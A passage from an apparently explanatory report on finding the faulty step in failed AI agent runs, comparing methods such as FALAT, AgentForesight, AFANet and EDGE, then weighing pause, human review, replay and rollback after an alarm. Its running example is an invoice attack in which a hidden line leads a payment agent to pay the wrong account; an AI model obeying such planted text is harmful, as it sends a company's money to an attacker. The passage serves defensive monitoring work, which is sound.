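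A near miss can still be useful, because a reviewer can check the surrounding steps. Bakish and colleagues' system came within three steps of the faulty one in 84% of the automatically assembled runs. But a window of three steps on either side can cover seven steps of a ten-step run, so this result is weaker than it sounds. FALAT came within five steps of the faulty one in at most 53% of the hand-built runs.

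Newer models also often miss the faulty step when they work without a graph. Zhao, Li and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 the 126 automatically assembled runs, with each step cut to 1,500 characters. The models identified the right step in 45% to 50% of runs.

AgentForesight, which must assess a run while it is still in progress, scores 57.7% on Who&When, compared with 38.1% for GPT-4.1. These percentages match 15 of 26 runs and 16 of 42 runs, so each score probably covers only the runs in which that model raised an alarm. If so, the two models located about the same number of faults.

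Methods that use less compute give less detail. AFANet, the small graph network from *Beyond LLM-Based Reasoning*, needs very little compute to run but identifies only the faulty agent and the type of error. Its F1 for finding the agent was 74.2% on a benchmark similar to its training data and 37.9% on Who&When, where GPT-4.1 scored 42.3%.

EDGE, the error graph by Hou and colleagues, is for runs with several related errors. To test whether one kind of error causes another, it repairs the first in a logged run, lets the model continue with the original tool results, and checks whether the second disappears. Hou and colleagues borrowed prompting styles from Who&When but tested EDGE on other benchmarks, including TRAIL. The graph raised GPT-oss-120B's score for naming the right error in the right place from 4.6% to 9.5% on TRAIL's general-assistant tasks, but the score stayed at zero on its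 software tasks.

These methods are also difficult to use after an anomaly alarm, because the alarm can be false. Every run in Who&When failed, and FALAT tells its language model that the final answer was wrong. At the company with 978 alarms a day, 889 of the flagged runs are benign, and a method that always picks out a faulty step would be wrong about each of them. The company needs to confirm that something went wrong before using such a method, or use one such as AgentForesight that can label a run safe.

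### Pause, ask, replay or roll back

The right response depends on how sure the company is and whether it can reverse the next action.

| Response | What it needs | Cost of a false alarm | Effect on the invoice attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the run | A score before the action takes place | A delay | Holds the money if the pause comes before step 7 |
| Ask a person | A reviewer and readable evidence | A few minutes of staff time | The reviewer can compare the two account numbers |
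| Replay from the source | A located fault, and steps that are safe to repeat | Extra model and tool calls | Reruns steps 4 to 8 without the hidden line |
| Roll back | A record of every change and a way to undo it | Loss of legitimate work | May fail once the bank has sent the money |

A pause is the easiest response to reverse, so it suits a detector with many false alarms. The company can also limit pauses to actions that are hard to undo. After an alarm, the payment agent could keep looking up vendors but would have to wait before paying one. After a long pause, the agent should read the vendor record again in case it has changed.

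A reviewer who sees only an anomaly score has to read the whole log, but a message such as "this account number came from the invoice, and the vendor record has a different one" takes seconds to check. About ten in eleven alarms would be false at Skynet's published rates, so reviewers may start approving everything by habit unless the evidence is this clear.

Before a replay, the company has to check that repeating a step is safe. Repeating a database lookup does no harm, but repeating a payment can send the money twice. Payment systems can prevent duplicates by giving each payment a unique identifier and refusing to process the same identifier twice. In this case, though, the corrected payment needs a new identifier because the first payment went to the wrong account. Someone therefore has to find out what happened to the first payment before the agent sends another.

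For a rollback, the company follows the dependencies forwards from the source to find everything the fault may have affected. It could use DriftNet's step labels for this too. The search also has to include anything the agents saved for later runs, such as the reader agent's list of known vendors.
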